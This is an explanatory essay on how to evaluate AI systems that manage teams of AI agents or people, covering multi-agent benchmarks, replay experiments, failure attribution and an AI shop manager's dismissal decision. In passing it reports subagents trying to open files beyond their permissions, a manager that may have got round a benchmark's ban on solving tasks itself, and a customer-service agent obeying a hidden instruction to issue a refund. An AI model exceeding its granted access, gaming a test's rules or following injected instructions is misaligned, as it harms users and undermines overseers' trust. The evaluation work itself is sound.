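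Some restrictions apply despite the delay. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so a trial can't use the shop's cameras to track morale. The EU's data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences. A separate directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Letting an algorithm dismiss delivery riders by itself, as in one half of Li and Bitterly's survey, would break that rule.

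The AI Act also regulates tests of high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on the market. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time, and the tester must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. That is long enough to study rotas, punctuality and early resignations, but not how an AI manager's hires turn out in their second year, which a developer would have to study after the system was on sale.

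## Can the manager be isolated when the workers are AI agents?

An evaluator can get much closer to isolating a manager when the workers are AI agents rather than people, because every manager can have an identical team. No two groups of people are alike, and a group that has already worked for one manager brings that experience to the next. Subagents can start afresh from the same model, with the same tools and an empty memory, as often as the evaluator likes. Neither differences between teams nor carryover from earlier managers then affects the comparison.

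Some noise and the match effect remain, since a subagent may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the team. If one manager writes clearer instructions for its subagents than another, the subagents' work will differ, and that difference is due to the manager. The evaluator should therefore hold constant only what the managers inherit.

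### Twelve managers and one pool of workers

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve language models the same pool of subagents and the same 258 tasks, grouped into 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The managing model can read only text and open only some of the folders, so it has to create subagents to examine images, recordings and the remaining files. The subagents run on the same two Gemma 4 models whichever model manages them. New or corrected files arrive before 44 of the tasks and can overturn earlier answers. A program checks each result, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

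The final score multiplies the share of tasks completed by the average of four measures of how the manager set up its subagents:

score = tasks completed × (tool precision + read-only compliance + file precision + choice of specialist) / 4

Tool precision is the share of granted tool types that a subagent used. File precision is the share of permitted files that it opened. Read-only compliance records whether the manager withheld file-changing tools when a subagent only needed to read files. Choice of specialist records whether subagents set up for images or audio opened files of that type.

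| Manager | Tasks completed | File precision | Average of the four measures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 49.2% | 0.81 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 45.7% | 0.77 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 47.5% | 0.80 | 51.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.3% | 44.4% | 0.76 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2% | 40.8% | 0.79 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5% | 36.6% | 0.76 | 49.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.3% | 41.9% | 0.76 | 49.0 |
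| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6% | 43.2% | 0.79 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.9% | 40.7% | 0.76 | 46.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.6% | 37.9% | 0.78 | 43.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5% | 11.7% | 0.44 | 15.3 |

No manager reached 50% file precision, so subagents typically had access to at least twice as many files as they opened. This is a security problem because a subagent that misbehaves can do more damage with wider access. But low precision isn't always a mistake. A manager that asks a subagent to find an error in 20 log files has to grant access to all 20. If the subagent finds the error in the third file it opens and stops, precision is 15%.

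File precision also doesn't measure whether the subagents had the access they needed. Each subagent tried to open files outside its permissions an average of 0.48 times under GPT-5.5 and 5.78 times under DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two managers had almost the same file precision. The subagents were the same under both, so the difference probably comes from the managers. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have sent subagents to look for files it hadn't given them permission to open.

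### Does the score measure management?

A fixed pool rules out differences between workers, so the difference in tasks completed between two models directly measures the manager effect for this pool and these tasks. Xiong and colleagues argue that this difference reflects management skill and not raw capability, but it includes much besides delegation. The manager also reads the subagents' reports, combines them with text it has read itself and produces the final answer, which is all that counts toward the score. A model that reasons better will get more answers right even if it delegates no better.

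The four measures of delegation do little to change this. Among the top eleven managers, the average of the four measures ranges only from 0.76 to 0.81, while the share of tasks completed ranges from 56.6% to 74.4%. If Fable 5 had given every subagent access to ten times as many files, its file precision would have fallen to about 5%, but its score would still have been about 52, enough for second place.

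An evaluator could use a simple form of replay to separate delegation from writing the final answer. The evaluator would save the reports that each manager's subagents produced and have every model write answers from every set of reports. If the reports from GPT-5.5's subagents lead to good answers no matter which model writes the answers, GPT-5.5 delegates well.

Each model also attempted the tasks only once. If the 258 tasks were independent, the difference in completion between two mid-table managers would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Giving every manager the same tasks reduces that margin, but tasks in the same scenario are linked, which increases it. Ten of the twelve scores lie within 9.9 points of one another, so a second run or a new set of tasks could easily reorder the middle of the table.

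Two entries are also unusual. Claude Opus 4.8 handled 124 requests that Fable 5 refused and ran one whole scenario in Fable 5's place. Gemma 4 31B managed copies of itself, which may have helped or hurt it.

### Barring the manager from the work

In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the manager's own ability to do the tasks from affecting the result. They barred the manager from using tools or answering by itself, and hid part of each task from it. Ten models each served as manager, choosing workers from the same pool of six models. The test covered eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5, and the lowest-scoring manager, Qwen3-30B, averaged 25.2.

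A manager that can see a problem can get around the ban by solving it and dictating the answer to a subagent. This may have happened with the maths problems. As manager, Qwen3-30B came third on maths with 69%, although the best of the six workers solved only 32% alone. It came last or joint last on the other seven kinds of task. A model that managed so badly elsewhere more likely solved the maths problems itself than split them up cleverly, although clever splitting could explain some of its score.

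Gao and colleagues also had an AI judge read the record of each run and rate the manager from 0 to 100 on splitting up the task, delegating it and combining the results. They told the judge to ignore whether the final answer was right and to mark managers down for vague roles, overlapping assignments and poorly chosen workers. On 400 runs, its delegation ratings correlated at 0.77 with those of one human annotator.

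A correlation of 0.77 between the human's and the judge's ratings is probably high enough to pick out terrible delegators but not to rank similar ones. The human's ratings account for only about 59% of the variation in the judge's, and some of that agreement must come from runs that were easy to tell apart because they were very good or very bad. The human and the judge may also use the same mistaken standard of good delegation. For example, a manager that sensibly gives a simple job to one worker could lose marks for not breaking it down. Before relying on such ratings, an evaluator should check that managers with higher ratings get better results on new tasks.

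### Choosing the right worker

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored delegation by a fixed rule. As manager, each of eleven models worked through a set of tasks and could hand part of any task to one of the other ten. A program classified each handover by the skill it seemed to need, then checked whether the manager had chosen the model with the best record on that skill.

Managers with no information about the other models made the best choice in 14.2% of handovers. When they could look up each model's record, the figure rose to 29.5%. When their instructions also contained a description compiled from developers' claims and public rankings, it fell to 7.5%. The quality of the final results hardly changed across these three conditions.

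Managers delegated too rarely for this test to show whether the choice of worker matters much. The managers with the best choices made only 122 handovers in about 4,700 tasks, so even perfect choices would have changed few results. Gao and colleagues estimate that ideal delegation would raise results by 15 to 31 points. This is a deliberately optimistic upper limit that assumes the manager hands every whole task to the model with the best record on the main skill involved.

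### From single tasks to a stream

AOS-Bench, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), deals with the manager's own ability by measuring it separately. It tests five systems, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it. A system first does every task alone. The same tasks then arrive while the system is already working, and it has to decide when to take on each one and which to run at the same time, on one computer with limited memory. It may create subagents for this. The measure of interest is

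loss = success on single tasks − success on the same tasks in a stream

These are the results for workloads of ten tasks, with a time limit of 150 minutes:

| System | Single tasks | Stream | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% | 79.7% | 1.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 74.3% | 68.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.3% | 70.9% | 14.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9% | 53.9% | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 54.4% | 25.1 |

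GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 are only 0.6 points apart on single tasks, but in the stream they delivered 54% and 68%, respectively. *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), similarly reports that models that reason at length do well on isolated tasks but often fail as managers.

GLM-5.3's behaviour on workloads of twenty tasks suggests a reason. In six of 15 runs it worked on only one or two tasks at a time, and across all the runs it never started a quarter of the tasks. But its behaviour varied. In three attempts at the same workload it took on 20, 8 and 8 tasks, and Kimi-K3 completed 30, 6 and 30 tasks in three attempts at a workload of thirty. In SwarmBench, by contrast, five repeats of the same test usually differed by only a point or two. Long workloads probably vary more because an early habit, such as finishing each task before starting another, affects everything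 that follows. A single run of a long workload is therefore weak evidence about the manager.

The subtraction removes most of the difference in raw ability, but not differences in speed. GLM-5.3 took about 360 minutes to do its tasks one after another, so it had to run an average of at least 2.4 at a time to finish within 150 minutes. GPT-5.6-sol needed only 129 minutes and could almost have managed without overlapping any tasks. The software also differed. GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code and Kimi-K3 in Kimi Code, so the gap between them is a difference between the two systems, and not necessarily between the models.

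The grading also has a fault. Three of the tasks save their answers to the same file, so two of them can't both pass when they appear in one workload. This lowered every system's score in the ten-task streams by at least 4 points, more than Opus 5's entire loss.

GLM-5.3's loss and Kimi-K3's differ by about 15 points. If the published margins of error are treated as independent, the margin of error on that difference is also about 15 points. The true margin may be smaller, because both systems faced the same workloads.

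### Compare the manager with a simple rule

The most useful experiment in AOS-Bench replaced GLM-5.3's decisions about when to start tasks with a fixed rule, while GLM-5.3 still solved the tasks.

| Who decides when to start tasks | Success, ten tasks | Success, twenty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: one at a time | 39.5% | 28.6% |
| Rule: two at a time | 56.6% | 42.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.9% | 44.4% |
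| GLM-5.3 with extra advice | 60.2% | 39.2% |

Always running two tasks at once came within four points of the best policy on both sizes of workload. GLM-5.3's management seems to add 14 to 16 points over the one-at-a-time rule, but between −3 and +2 points over the two-at-a-time rule. An evaluator who tried only the one-at-a-time rule would have credited the model with a gain that always running two tasks can provide.

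AOS-Bench tested the rules only with GLM-5.3, which lost far more than Opus 5 in the ten-task streams, so its results don't show that AI managers in general are no better than a rule. To find out what Opus 5's management is worth, an evaluator would have to run a rule with Opus 5 solving the tasks. That rule should be chosen before seeing the results, because the best of many rules will look good partly by luck.

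A random manager is also useful as a baseline. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) used one in MA-Gym, a simulator of office projects such as marketing campaigns and contract negotiations. GPT-5 managed 20 projects in three ways. In the random version, the type of each action was random and GPT-5 only filled in the details. In the step-by-step version, GPT-5 reasoned before every action and could revise the plan at any time. In the third version, GPT-5 assigned every task to a worker at the start and did not intervene after that.

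| Manager | Goals reached | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assign everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The random manager completed none of its tasks but still scored 0.432 for respecting constraints, so the 0.475 for assigning everything at the start is hardly better than chance. Without the random manager for comparison, that score might have looked like a moderate success. Assigning everything at the start clearly beat managing step by step on goals, and Masters and colleagues suggest that a manager's interventions can sometimes do harm. Newer models may intervene more wisely than GPT-5 did in 2025, but to show it they would have to beat assigning everything at the start.

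A model trained to manage other models can still do worse than a fixed rule. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) tested Conductor, a model trained to split up tasks and assign the parts, with six small worker models. Conductor averaged 44.0 across eight benchmarks, while a rule that had every worker attempt the whole task in parallel scored 46.0. Wu and Lu's own trained manager, DEORCH, scored 51.5.

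The alternative also needs the same budget as the managed team. In SwarmBench, a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent scored 26.2 on writing long reports, and 31.3 with a whole team's budget. A team managed by Haiku 4.5 scored 40.5. Some of the remaining lead may come from the other models on the team rather than Haiku 4.5's management.

### When the best manager depends on the team

An identical team makes a comparison fair, but the result may hold only for that team. In this invented example, two managers each lead two teams of AI agents on the same tasks:

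| | Team P | Team Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Manager B | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| Average | 56 | 53 | 54.5 |

A test with team P alone would show A ahead by 8 points, but an owner who then used A with team Q would score 6 points lower than with B.

Each score is the sum of several parts:

score = overall average + manager effect + team effect + match effect + noise

This example leaves out noise and measures manager effects relative to the average of the two managers. Manager A is 0.5 above the overall average of 54.5, and B is 0.5 below it. Team P is 1.5 above and team Q is 1.5 below. The predicted score for A with P is therefore 54.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 56.5. The actual score is 60, so the match effect is +3.5. The match effect is also +3.5 for B with Q, and it is −3.5 for the other two pairings. In this example, the match between manager and team matters much more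 than which manager is better on average.

An owner who can use only one manager should choose B if more than 57% of the teams are like Q. An owner who can use both can give A to teams like P and B to teams like Q. If there are equal numbers of each kind of team, the average is 58, compared with 55 for using A everywhere.

### Run every manager with every team

A crossed design is an experiment that runs every manager with every team. An evaluator can do this with AI agents, but companies can hardly do it with people, so a mover design has to rely on whichever pairings happened to occur.

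Each pairing needs at least two runs, because a single score can't separate the match effect from noise. Suppose repeated runs show that each score in the example has a standard deviation of 3 points. A's advantage over B changes by 14 points between the two teams, with a standard deviation of 6, so the match effect is probably real. A's average lead is 1 point, with a standard deviation of 3, so it could easily be luck.

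Once the noise is known, adding teams usually helps more than adding runs. If match effects have a standard deviation of 3.5 points across teams, comparing two managers on one team leaves an error of about 5 points in their average difference, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the test. With ten teams, the error falls to about 1.6 points.

Testing the managers with several pools of workers needn't be expensive. Running all twelve managers through ClawArena-Team once cost about $312 at the list prices Xiong and colleagues used. Ten pools with three runs each would cost about $9,400, plus the subagents' running costs.

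The teams should differ in ways that the owner's real teams might. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger workers could let a sloppy manager succeed, and that weaker ones could force a careful manager to grant wider access. The teams should also include models from several developers. In DecisionBench, GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though in only 52 handovers. A manager with that tendency could look much better with a team of OpenAI models than with a mixed one.

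Wu and Lu's study comes close to a small crossed design. They paired each of two pools of workers with Conductor, DEORCH and an ordinary model acting as planner. Conductor and DEORCH had trained with the first pool but never worked with the second. The table also includes the parallel rule and the best single worker in each pool.

| Manager or rule | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 39.2 | 40.8 |
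| All workers in parallel | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary model as planner | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Conductor | 44.0 | 40.9 |
| DEORCH | 51.5 | 50.2 |

Conductor led the ordinary planner by 7.4 points with the first pool but by 0.4 with the second. Its advantage came almost entirely from being fitted to the first pool's workers, so an owner who replaced them would lose nearly all of it. DEORCH kept most of its lead, probably because Wu and Lu designed it to plan without information about which workers it has and had a separate program choose them.

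### From AI workers to people

An owner whose workers are AI agents can use such results directly, as long as the tested teams resemble the real ones. Owners with human staff need evidence that the results carry over, but none of these benchmarks used human workers. MA-Gym's "human" workers are simulated. Weidmann, Xu and Deming found that managers' success with AI teams predicted their success with human teams, but all the managers in their experiment were people.

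Some skills should carry over from managing AI agents to managing people. Any manager has to notice that work is waiting, give it to someone who can do it and update old answers when the facts change. A manager that leaves a quarter of its tasks untouched when it runs subagents will probably neglect work in a shop as well, although an idle employee might ask for something to do.

Other results could be reversed with human workers. A manager can create a new subagent for every small job and discard it afterwards, but an employee given a new role every ten minutes would soon leave. These benchmarks also wouldn't penalize leniency like Luna's and Mona's, because subagents don't ask for leave or arrive late.

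Adding human teams to the crossed design would show which results also hold for human workers. If manager A does better than manager B with AI teams but worse with human teams, the kind of worker changes which manager is better, just as the switch from team P to team Q did.

The human part of the design will be by far the most expensive, because telling two similar managers apart can take hundreds of teams per manager. It makes sense to first use AI teams and simple rules to narrow the field to two or three managers.

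## Can the same situation be rerun under a different manager?

When the workers are AI agents, an evaluator can often use replay, which means saving a team's situation in the middle of a job, restoring it, and running the rest of the job again with a different decision or a different manager. A test with a fixed team gives every manager the same starting point, but the managers soon create different problems. Replay can give each of them the same half-finished job, with the same confused subagent and missing file. When the workers are people, an evaluator can restore only what the manager saw.

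### How replay works

1. Choose a moment in a recorded job just before the manager makes a decision.
2. Restore the team as it was then, including its messages, files, memories and tools.
3. Let the original manager, A, carry on to the end and record the outcome. Repeat this many times, because a language model can respond differently each time.
4. Restore the same moment, substitute another decision or another manager, B, and run the team to the end equally often.
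5. Subtract one average outcome from the other.

For n reruns under each manager:

effect of B at this moment = (sum of outcomes under B) / n − (sum of outcomes under A) / n

The third step is necessary even though A's result is already on record, because evaluators mostly investigate jobs that failed. Suppose A and B would each complete a certain job half the time, and the evaluator reruns one of A's failures from the start under B. B succeeds in half of the reruns and so looks like the better manager, but A would have succeeded just as often if it had been rerun too.

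Replay can take a lot of runs. If a team completes a job 60% of the time under B and 50% under A, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

reruns under each manager. An evaluator can reduce this number by giving both managers the same luck, for example by making the same tools fail at the same times. If that produced a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, 192 reruns each would be enough. But as Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out, it is hard to keep the luck matched once the two runs diverge. The tenth random number might decide whether a search fails in one run and whether a payment fails in the other.

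Even 384 reruns of one situation show only which manager does better in that situation. As with teams, adding situations usually helps more than adding reruns. The evaluator should also draw the situations at random from the manager's work, because a manager that is good in emergencies may be worse on ordinary days.

### One decision or the whole manager

Replay can measure the effect of changing one decision or of changing the manager from that decision onwards. The two effects can even have opposite signs. In this invented example, a data file arrives damaged halfway through a job:

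| Who decides what to do about the file | Who manages afterwards | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% |
| B | A | 45% |
| B | B | 60% |

B splits the repair among three subagents and then checks whether their pieces fit together. A never makes that check, so splitting the repair does harm when A manages the work that follows. An evaluator who tested only that decision would conclude that B was worse, although handing the job over to B would raise the success rate by 10 points.

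Neither comparison shows what would have happened if B had managed the job from the start. B might have asked for a backup of the file, or it might have run into worse problems earlier.

A manager that takes over halfway also inherits its predecessor's mistakes, which can greatly affect its results. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a test in which agents repaired a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each repair, but only 36.5% when the agents had to build on earlier repairs.

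How the evaluator presents the old manager's record can also matter. In another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory file than when the same words appeared as the model's own earlier thought. If A's messages appear in B's history as B's own, B may fail to correct A's errors. An owner who plans to replace A in the middle of a job can make the test realistic by giving B the record as a predecessor's notes.

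### What has to be restored

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, set out when a replay gives an unbiased answer. The trace is the record of everything the team has written and read. If it contains everything that affects what happens next, restoring the trace restores the situation. They distinguish three cases:

- Recorded: the trace includes every tool result, memory and choice of who acts next, and the evaluator restores all of it.
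- Resampled: something random is missing from the trace, such as whether a search tool will time out, but the replay draws it again with the right probabilities. The average is still correct, though noisier.
- Hidden: something that matters is neither in the trace nor drawn again correctly. Replay then comes with no guarantee, and more reruns don't help.

The reruns must also be independent, and the evaluator has to choose how many to run without looking at the results. An evaluator who keeps rerunning until B is ahead will usually get that result even if B is no better.

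Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that a restored situation can easily differ from the original. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued each from its snapshot with a fixed sequence of actions and no language model. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, but the restored runs differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that as well, all 24 matched.

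Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in every state, even when they differed from the original. An evaluator who checked only whether the copies agreed would have approved the replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unaltered original.

A mismatch of this kind may be harmless when comparing managers. The final grade was the same in all 24 states, and the average outcome is still unbiased if each rerun draws new tool failures at the right rate. The agreement among the copies is more worrying, because it came from using the same random draws. If 400 reruns all start at the same point in the random sequence, they may all have the same early tool failure, and the margin of error will be far too small.

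Language models add randomness of their own. Shah notes that hosted models can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, partly because the provider processes many customers' requests together. A model running on the evaluator's own computer, handling one request at a time from a fixed starting point, replayed exactly. For most comparisons of managers, the average result is enough, so hosted models are adequate as long as the provider hasn't changed or withdrawn them since the original run.

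Actions outside the computer are harder to undo. A manager that has paid an invoice or emailed a customer can't take it back, and a rerun with live tools would pay the invoice again. Shah used simulated tools and excluded real ones with side effects. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, list irreversible actions and outside services that change among the limits of replay. A simulated payment system is probably adequate for testing whether a manager pays the right supplier, but simulating a customer's reply to an email requires a much bigger assumption, that a real customer would reply similarly.

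### How few reruns can be enough

Ranking several alternatives can take far fewer reruns than proving a 10-point difference. Chen and colleagues tested this with two agents, one that wrote a plan for solving a problem and one that followed the plan and wrote the graded answer. The planner is a very simple kind of manager. At each decision they drew several alternative plans, ran each to the end, and scored it by

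credit for a plan = its average result − average result of the other plans

Rankings based on four reruns per plan had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16. Two separate sets of 16 reruns had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 is close to the highest result this comparison could show. A separate model trained on the same runs to predict each plan's value reached 0.29. Chen and colleagues also used the credits to train the two agents, which then scored 8.28 points higher on a set of maths problems than agents trained with the better of two existing methods.

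With n alternatives and c reruns of each, the noise in one credit has a variance of

(σ² / c) × n / (n − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the results that follow a given plan. The formula has no term for the size of the team, and in six teams with 2 to 10 decisions per job, the observed noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction. But evaluating more decisions still costs more. Eight reruns spread over five decisions leave fewer than two for each, so there is nothing to compare. A long assignment under a real manager can contain hundreds of decisions, and σ² may be much larger because so much can happen after each one.

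### Finding the decision that caused a failure

Developers also use replay to find out where a failed job went wrong. In Shah's example, a customer service agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund did the damage, but that step only carried out the agent's earlier decision.

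Shah's method goes back to each step in turn, keeps everything before it, and lets the same agent decide again from there. The failure rates here are invented:

| Agent decides again from | Bad refunds after that |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% |
| Deciding on the refund | 30% |
| Issuing the refund | 100% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as deciding to give the refund, but only because redoing the lookup means redoing the decision too. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which deciding again still makes a statistically detectable difference, which he calls the point of commitment. Here, that step is the refund decision. The method also correctly identified the middle step of an artificial three-step process in which Shah had made that step decisive.

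Shah's rule may not be the most useful one for judging managers. Suppose a manager has ten opportunities to notice that a subagent is using the wrong file, and noticing at any of them would save the job. Shah's rule attributes the failure to the tenth missed opportunity. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a definition common in other research that attributes it to the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome, which here is the first. A developer who wants to prevent the next failure should probably fix whatever made the manager miss the mistake all ten times.

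### Asking a model to read the log

Asking a language model to read the log of a failed job and name the agent at fault takes far fewer resources than rerunning the job. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tried this on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best methods named the right agent about 54% of the time and the right step about 14% of the time. The task is hard partly because an early mistake can spread from agent to agent (Qi, Ma and colleagues, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, 2026), so the failure may become visible long after its cause.

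In 2026, Shah still cited 14% as the best result, but that figure comes from 2024 and early 2025 models, and current ones probably do better. The score measures agreement with people who read the same logs, so even a perfect score would not prove that the named step caused the failure.

Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to that dataset, partly fixes this by replaying jobs up to a chosen step and inserting one error there, so the step to blame is known in each of its 12,326 cases. That makes it a fairer test for log readers, although inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make by themselves. Most research on failures still doesn't rerun anything. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures, one model found a single paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three.

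A log reader can easily mistake something common for a cause. In a safety test of agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks had reached the agent through the response of an online service. But 84.6% of the classified test cases used service responses, so the finding doesn't show that these responses are especially dangerous. Similarly, a log may show that one subagent was involved in most of a team's failures because the manager gave it most of the work.

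Reading a log is still useful, since engineers often find faults that way and a reader who understands the system can rule out most steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a log reader's verdict if researchers had first checked that reader's verdicts against executed replays on a representative set of cases. Until then, an evaluator can ask a model to pick out, say, five suspicious decisions from a log of 200 and rerun only those.

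### Dividing the credit for a shared result

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know how much each member contributed to a team's result. A difference reward, an idea David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed for teams of artificial agents, compares the team's result with what it would have been without that member:

difference reward = team's result − result with the member removed or replaced by a stated default

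In this invented example, manager A leads two equally good workers, and the result is the number of jobs they complete in a day:

| Who is present | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Nobody, or A alone | 0 |
| One worker | 30 |
| A and one worker | 36 |
| Both workers, no manager | 60 |
| A and both workers | 90 |

The team completed 90 jobs. Without A, it would complete 60, so A's difference reward is 30. Without one of the two workers, it would complete 36, so each worker's difference reward is 54. The three rewards add up to 138, which is more than 90 because the extra output from working together counts in full for everyone who was needed to produce it.

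The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, removes this double counting. The evaluator imagines the members joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. A comes first in two of the six orders and adds nothing, second in two and adds 6, and last in two and adds 30. A's average is (0 + 0 + 6 + 6 + 30 + 30) / 6 = 12. Each worker gets 39, and the shares now add up to 90.

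Three members form only eight possible groups, but twenty form more than a million, so an evaluator of a large team has to sample some of the orders in which members can be added. Shah uses Shapley values to divide blame among decisions instead of agents. In one of his tests, a job failed only if two steps both went wrong, and his figures imply that each went wrong 30% of the time when the agent decided again. Going back to the first step means redoing both, which reduces the failure rate from 100% to 9%. Going back to the second reduces it to 30%. These reductions of 91 and 70 points add up to 161, although redoing both steps reduces the failure rate by only 91. The Shapley values were 44 and 45 points, which add up to 89.

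A fair division like this doesn't predict what would happen if the owner replaced the manager. Suppose manager B would complete 96 jobs a day with the same two workers, compared with A's 90. Replacing A with B would gain 6 jobs a day, even though A's Shapley value is 12. That value doesn't depend on B, and it depends partly on how A does with a single worker, which is irrelevant to an owner who has two. A difference reward answers the owner's question only if B is the default. It is then 90 − 96 = −6, which is A's manager effect relative to B.

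Removing the manager also needs care. If the evaluator just deletes A's messages, the workers may wait for instructions that never arrive. Chen and colleagues show that deleting an agent this way can change what the others read, and that more reruns won't remove the resulting bias. To find out how the workers would do without a manager, the evaluator has to tell them they have none and let them divide the work themselves.

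### What can't be restored with people

An evaluator can't return a human employee to an earlier day or erase the memory of a warning from manager A. Unusually, much of an AI agent's past is text that someone can edit. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with one another. After researchers replaced 78 of the 80 recorded rounds with invented friendly ones, one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

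In a shop with human staff, an evaluator can still rerun some decisions on paper, because their results hardly depend on how anyone reacts. Suppose the manager ordered 40 sandwiches and the shop sold 30. With an order of 35, it would have sold the same 30 and wasted five fewer. But if all 40 sold, the records don't show how many more customers wanted one, so the evaluator can't tell whether ordering 50 would have been better.

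### Seven models and one late employee

Andon Labs replayed the manager's side of the dismissal at Andon Market. According to TechFeed's summary of The Decoder's report, Andon Labs gave the same scenario to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. More capable models tended to choose dismissal more consistently. After a user on X predicted that the older GPT-4o wouldn't fire the worker, Andon Labs tested that model too, and it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

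Three runs per model are very few. At 95% confidence, a model that recommends dismissal in all three runs could have a true rate as low as 29%, and one that never recommends it could have a rate as high as 71%. The difference between the four models and GPT-5.6 Terra is probably real, but the test can't rank the models in between.

It also doesn't show which models were right. After a dismissal, the shop would be short of staff for a while, and the replacement might be better or worse. None of the 21 replays continued into that period. Andon Labs called the original dismissal "a single event" in a post that The Star quotes, and the replays add further decisions about that event without adding any outcomes.

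A test that begins by asking for a decision also misses Luna's main failure, which was going months without noticing that a decision was due. To test for that, an evaluator would have to give each model the same memory system and the shop's messages and shift records day by day, then check whether it raised the problem unprompted.

The same kind of test was more informative about hiring. When Andon Labs replayed the choice of a replacement, the agent in all 21 runs recommended hiring an applicant with several warning signs and treated frequent job changes as broad experience. If every candidate manager makes the same choice, swapping one for another makes no difference at that point, however well the applicant would have done the job. Replaying a decision can therefore show that the choice of manager has close to no effect there, but it can't measure the effect when the managers disagree.

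Instructions mattered more than the choice of model. After Andon Labs reminded the models of the previous worker's conduct, 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references before hiring. Luna then gave the applicant a paid trial shift although it had failed to reach any of the references, and 17 of 21 replays recommended hiring anyway. None of the seven models reliably recommended against hiring at this point, and the applicant was turned down only because Andon Labs required at least one successful reference check.

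### Simulated employees

An evaluator could continue the replay past the decision by using a language model to simulate the employee. Given the worker's shift records and messages, the model would generate the worker's reaction to a warning or a dismissal, and whether they arrive late or on time in the following weeks. This could cover three months in an afternoon, which is attractive when real results are slow to arrive.

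In Chen and colleagues' terms, the employee's reasons for being late are missing from the record. Simulation compensates for this only if the simulated employee behaves in each possible way about as often as the real one would. Otherwise, the evaluator gets a precise result that describes only the simulated employee.

Suppose dismissing the worker would cost the shop $3,000 in recruitment and lost sales, while a formal warning would cost $500 if the worker then improved and $6,000 if not. If 70% of simulated workers improve after a warning, it costs $2,150 on average, and the manager that chose it looks better. But if only 40% of real workers would improve, a warning costs $3,800 on average, and the manager that chose dismissal made the better choice.

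The evaluator can at least report how much the conclusion depends on the simulation. In this example, the warning is the better choice if more than about 55% of workers would improve after being warned. An owner with years of experience in shops may have a good idea whether that is realistic, and can disagree with the assumption without rerunning the simulation.

Small errors in a simulation also grow over time. If simulated staff resign at a rate of 1% a week and real staff at 3%, the difference is small after one week, but after 26 weeks 77% of the simulated staff would remain and only 45% of the real staff. Simulated employees are therefore least reliable for slow outcomes, which are the reason evaluators want to use them.

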